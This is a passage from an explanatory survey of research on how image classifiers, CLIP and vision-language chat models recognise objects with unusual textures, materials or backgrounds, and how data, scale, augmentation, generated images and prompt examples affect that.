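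In the same study, Eppel and colleagues asked models to find the same material on a different object. The leading chat models did nearly as well as people in realistic 3D scenes, but much worse with flat patches of texture. The researchers also took 130 photographs of objects covered in materials such as sand, spices, paint and wrapping paper, to check their results on shape. These photographs would suit a naming test because the same object appears in several materials.

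*AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) tests whether models recognise a material when the lighting or the object's shape changes. Models had to choose which of two rendered objects had the same material as a third, and the test covered 135 materials. The table shows the larger models' percentage accuracy. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 49.9 |
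| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 60.9 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 72.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 77.0 |
| People | 80.2 |

Chat models have improved quickly. LLaVA-1.6 (also called LLaVA-NeXT) does no better than guessing, while Qwen3.8 scores about three points below people. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues suggest that newer encoders may be part of the reason, since Qwen3-VL's encoder is based on SigLIP 2 and LLaVA-1.6's is based on CLIP. Size alone does not explain the improvement, because LLaVA-1.6 is larger than Qwen3-VL.

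Qwen3.8 does slightly better than people when the lighting changes (79.9% against 77.3%) but clearly worse when the shape changes (74.1% against 83.1%). It is also too likely to label two materials as the same. When it reported a difference in both gloss and metallic look between objects that differed in roughness or in how metallic they were, it still labelled the materials the same 39.5% of the time, compared with 14% for people.

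Given these results, a current chat model would probably notice that a backpack is made of glass, but neither study tested whether it would still call the object a backpack. The closed models tested on shape and texture date from 2024 and early 2025, and the 2026 study covers only open models.

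## Larger models, more data and training on generated images

Training on generated pictures of objects with unusual surfaces or surroundings raises a small network's accuracy on ImageNet-D from 8.6% to 27.9%. On real photographs, however, it raises accuracy only 1.3 points more than extra training on ordinary photographs does. More pretraining data and larger models also improve results on some tests, but the gains depend largely on what the data contain and how researchers measure them.

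### More pretraining data

Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. One was trained only on standard ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The other was first trained on ImageNet-22K, which has about 14 million images in roughly 22,000 classes. The second version did better on all three parts of ImageNet-D, with the largest gain on background.

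Changing the architecture had a narrower effect. When trained only on standard ImageNet, Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt beat an ordinary vision transformer on the background images but did slightly worse on texture and material. The texture and material sets have only about 500 images each, so these losses could be due to chance.

ImageNet-22K may help simply by improving classification in general, since models with higher ImageNet accuracy also tend to score higher on ImageNet-D. The larger collection adds both classes and images, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Both versions of ConvNeXt learned from labels, so the result may not apply to CLIP.

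Training CLIP-style models on more web data of the same kind improves accuracy only slightly on CounterAnimal, the set of animal photographs with common and uncommon backgrounds. Wang and colleagues tested ViT-B/16 models trained on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B, which has about five times as many image–caption pairs. With the larger dataset, accuracy on the photographs with uncommon backgrounds rose from 52.2% to 53.2%, and the gap between the two groups narrowed from 20.9 to 20.0 points. They had chosen the photographs using a LAION-400M model, which should have favoured the LAION-2B model.

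### Why varied data made CLIP robust

The case for more varied data comes mainly from natural shifts. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible reasons for CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their variety, the captions used in training, the captions used in testing, and the contrastive loss. They measured effective robustness, which for a model *f* is

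$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

Here β is the trend among ImageNet-trained models. For example, these models lose about 12 points on ImageNet-V2, so one with 75% accuracy on ImageNet should get about 63% on ImageNet-V2. A model with the same ImageNet accuracy that gets 69% on ImageNet-V2 has an effective robustness of about six points.

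To test the effect of captions, the researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one ResNet-50 on the photographs and these captions with CLIP's method, and another on the same photographs with class labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness on most of the shifted sets, and both had far less than OpenAI's CLIP.

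In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues used YFCC-15M, a more varied collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr images. They trained an encoder on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the captions.

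Factors other than the variety of the training set made little or no difference to effective robustness, so captions seem to help mainly by making a varied training set easy to assemble. But a varied set may simply include the kinds of image used in the test.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this by separating natural images from renditions, such as sketches and paintings with flat or simplified textures. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of a version of LAION-400M without near-duplicates. The researchers then trained ViT-B/32 from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table shows percentage accuracy on test images they sorted in the same way.

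| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Replacing under a quarter of the natural training images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and barely changed accuracy on other images. If glass backpacks are rare online, a larger sample of the web may include too few images of them to improve accuracy as much.

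Training a model on images that show an attribute only on the wrong objects can even lower its accuracy. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* tested this with sketches by training CLIP on mostly natural images with different additions. The table shows percentage accuracy on sketches of a fixed group of classes.

| Added to the natural images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
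| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Other styles, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of other classes on the answer list | 28.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of classes not on the answer list | 36.9 |
| Other styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3 |

Training on sketches of other classes lowered accuracy slightly when those classes were possible answers, and raised it when they were not. The researchers suggest that CLIP may learn the shortcut of assigning any sketch to a class it has seen sketched. The same could happen with textures. If most knitted things online are sweaters, hats and scarves, training on more web images might strengthen the link between knitting and "sweater" and make a knitted backpack harder to name. The experiment supports this only by analogy, because it varied the style of the entire picture rather than the texture of an object.

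### Larger models

ImageNet-D offers little evidence about how size affects CLIP's accuracy, because its creators used a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, to select the images. Among classifiers trained on labels, accuracy rises from 8.3% for ResNet-18 to 14.4% for ResNet-152. But ViT-L/16 gets 9.3%, while the smaller ViT-B/16 gets 12.0%. ViT-L/16 is also less accurate on ImageNet, so despite its size it was not the better classifier to begin with.

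An analysis of CLIP's internal components gives a more favourable picture of size. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector **x** from inside CLIP as a sum of a few components:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i, \qquad R_j \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

Each **v**ᵢ is a fixed direction, such as one that responds to clip art, *a*ᵢ is its strength in a particular image, and **b** is a constant. The autoencoder has 30,000 components but uses at most 64 per image. The second formula estimates how much component *j* contributes to *y*, the similarity between the image and a caption.

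The researchers looked for images that scored highly for a class they did not belong to, and flagged components that contributed far more than they normally do for that class. After checking these by hand, they listed over 220 failures. Most involved ambiguous words (a "crane" can be a bird or a machine) or compound nouns. Another 57 involved spurious correlations, in which something that often accompanies an object raises the score for that object.

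They then used AUC to measure how well CLIP models of different sizes separate real examples of a class from these misleading images. AUC is the probability that a random real example has a higher similarity to the class caption than a random misleading image does. Larger models did better, both on these images and on images of unrelated classes.

This comparison slightly favours the larger models, because Dreyer and colleagues found the failures by examining ViT-B/16, and some may be specific to that model. The largest model, ViT-H/14, was also trained on different data from the others.

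A real improvement in AUC doesn't necessarily raise accuracy on changed backgrounds, because AUC compares different images using the same caption, while classification compares different captions for the same image. Some made-up similarity scores show how one can improve without the other.

| Model | Bench in a pool, caption "bench" | Empty pool, caption "bench" | Bench in a pool, caption "swimming trunks" |
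|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Larger | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The smaller model gives the "bench" caption a higher similarity to the empty pool than to the picture with a bench. The larger model ranks the two pictures correctly, so its AUC on them is perfect. But both models still label the bench "swimming trunks", because that caption has the higher similarity. This could be one reason models much larger than ViT-L/14 did only slightly better on COVAR's new backgrounds.

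### Standard augmentations

Data augmentation gives a network altered copies of its training images so that it learns to ignore the alterations. Zhang and colleagues tested four such methods on ResNet-50. Their table gives percentage accuracy for every test except ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. For ImageNet-C it gives a standard measure of error (lower is better).

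| Training | Alteration | ImageNet | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 65.82 | 81.74 | 10.22 |
| Stylized ImageNet | Textures taken from paintings | 63.42 | 78.45 | 8.81 |
| AugMix | Blends of several distorted copies | 66.88 | 74.70 | 8.75 |
| ANT | Noise designed to cause errors | 65.95 | 76.74 | 10.09 |
| DeepAugment | Distortions made by other networks | 66.54 | 70.31 | 9.37 |

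All four methods reduce errors on ImageNet-C, but none improves accuracy on ImageNet-D, even though the way its images were selected should have made the methods look better than they are. One of the surrogate models used in the selection was an ordinary ResNet-50, whose mistakes are probably more like those of the ordinary network in the table than those of the augmented networks.

Training on Stylized ImageNet might still help with texture, but Zhang and colleagues report only the overall score for this experiment. Texture images make up about a tenth of ImageNet-D, so a ten-point gain on them would raise the overall score by only about one point, and a small loss on background could offset that.

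### Fine-tuning on generated objects

The most direct remedy is to train on the kind of image that causes the errors. Zhang and colleagues continued training a partly trained ResNet-18 for ten epochs, or passes through the data. They added 111,098 images to the original ImageNet photographs in the training set. In one run these were ImageNet photographs, and in another they were generated images that the surrogate models had classified correctly. Both sets had the same number of images per class. The table shows percentage accuracy.

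| Added images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68 | 21.51 | 8.60 |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.78 | 24.78 | 10.40 |
| Generated images | 56.56 | 26.12 | 27.86 |

The run with extra photographs is the right baseline for the generated images, because the extra images in both runs cover only the 113 classes of ImageNet-D. This makes the network more likely to predict those classes, which could by itself raise its scores on ImageNet-D and ObjectNet. Over this baseline, the generated images add 17.5 points on ImageNet-D and 1.3 points on ObjectNet.

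The first figure overstates what the network learned about unusual objects. Stable Diffusion made both the training and test images from the same classes, attributes and prompt templates, with no attributes held out for testing. The test images were therefore harder examples of familiar combinations. For example, the network may have trained on several knitted backpacks that the surrogates recognised before being tested on one that they did not.

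ResNet-18 may also have adapted to the look of Stable Diffusion's images. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) finds that CLIP's image vectors separate human and AI-generated images and are particularly sensitive to statistical patterns at medium scales. If ResNet-18 also picks up such patterns, training on any Stable Diffusion images could improve its accuracy on ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues did not train it on plain generated images of backpacks and ladles, which would measure this effect.

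ObjectNet avoids this problem because its images are real photographs. It has more than 18,000 of them, so the 1.3-point difference is probably more than sampling error. But the paper gives only one result for each training set, so some of the difference could come from variation between training runs. The extra ImageNet photographs were also probably repeats, since the original training set was already included. If so, the generated pictures were the only new images, and their small advantage may have come from being new rather than from their unusual attributes.

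Targeted training has had a clearer effect on real images when researchers knew the misleading attribute in advance. Dreyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect melanoma, using image vectors from a medical version of CLIP. When they made the test photographs redder, the classifier's accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%. They then randomly shifted the training vectors along the direction that represents redness and retrained the classifier. After this, reddening the photographs lowered accuracy by about 5 points instead of 21. They tested only the attribute they had varied, so the result does not show whether the training would help with other misleading cues.

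Other researchers have fine-tuned vision-language models on generated images, but for different purposes. *A Visual Leap in CLIP Compositionality Reasoning through Generation of Counterfactual Sets* (2025) generated sets of pictures that differed slightly in content, and reports gains mainly in complex spatial reasoning. *CF-VLM* (2025) also used generated counterfactual pictures and captions. No published experiment appears to have fine-tuned CLIP on some textures, materials and backgrounds and tested it on others in real photographs.

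### Training chat models against misleading cues

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests chat models on unseen cues and real images. The researchers started with 11,225 multiple-choice image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers narrowed these to 194 errors that seemed to come from a misleading feature, such as ski poles carried by someone walking. The researchers then generated ten scenes with each feature and ten without it, and kept the 124 features that lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for at least one of three chat models.

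They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B on 70% of the features, used another 10% to monitor training, and tested the models on the rest. The table gives percentage accuracy on the original images for the unseen features and on ordinary questions from the same sources. Guessing would score about 41% on the unseen features.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama, unseen features | Qwen, unseen features | Llama, ordinary | Qwen, ordinary |
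|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6 | 35.2 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 34.4 | 71.2 | 79.8 |
| Original images with misleading features | 59.2 | 45.6 | 66.5 | 81.4 |
| Generated images with misleading features | 80.0 | 78.4 | 56.8 | 67.2 |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 74.5 |

Fine-tuning on generated images improved accuracy on unseen features by 38 points for Llama and 43 for Qwen. The gain carried over to real test images, so it can't be due only to the generator's style. Practice with the question format doesn't explain it either, because fine-tuning on ordinary questions helped Llama much less and Qwen not at all. Training on the generated images also worked better than training on the originals, but there were ten times as many generated images.

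After fine-tuning, Llama's accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 17 points and Qwen's by 14. Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the models learned to use the whole scene, and that some of their earlier accuracy had come from shortcuts. Another possible explanation is that the models learned to avoid the most obvious option. That option is wrong in every generated training example, and avoiding it would raise accuracy on unseen misleading features but lower it on ordinary questions. The researchers also generated matching scenes without the misleading features. The fine-tuned models' accuracy on those scenes would have been a good test of this explanation, but the paper does not report it.

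Adding a warning to the prompt gave about a third of the improvement without retraining. The researchers told the models that the image might contain misleading features and asked them to describe any such features before answering. Accuracy on the original images rose from 35.5% to 50.0% for Llama and from 37.9% to 51.6% for Qwen, while accuracy on ordinary questions changed by at most two points.

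These results are only partly about attribute shifts, because about 70% of the features are objects that often appear together or that dominate the scene. Background context and physical properties such as texture and material are smaller categories, and the paper does not give the fine-tuning gains for each category. Each test run used only about 25 original images, although the researchers averaged five runs with different splits.

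### Examples in the prompt

A chat model can also learn from solved examples in its prompt, without changes to its weights. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, using pictures that contradict patterns in a model's training data, such as a peacock with three legs or a diamond-shaped stop sign. The questions were about the number of legs, the colour of an animal, the shape of a sign, the direction an object faced or the relative position of two objects.

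With 16 examples, the accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL model (235 billion parameters) rose by 27.2 points on the unexpected pictures but by only 2.9 points on pictures that matched expectations. The same image generator had processed both kinds of picture, so familiarity with its style can't explain the difference. The ResNet-18 experiment lacked this control.

The examples helped larger models much more. For animals in unusual colours, the gain was 0.3 points for the version with 4 billion parameters, 6.7 for 8 billion, 15.3 for 32 billion and 18.9 for 235 billion. Gains on sign shapes also grew with model size, ranging from 2.3 to 15.6 points. The examples came from the same task as the question and included other unexpected pictures where possible, so they usually showed the same kind of conflict as the question.

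In this task, the model also gets an object's colour or shape wrong because the object is familiar. ImageNet-D tests the reverse problem, in which an unfamiliar attribute, such as a backpack's knitted texture, leads the model to misidentify the object. Asking models to name the animal or sign in the same pictures would test whether examples also help them identify objects with unfamiliar attributes.
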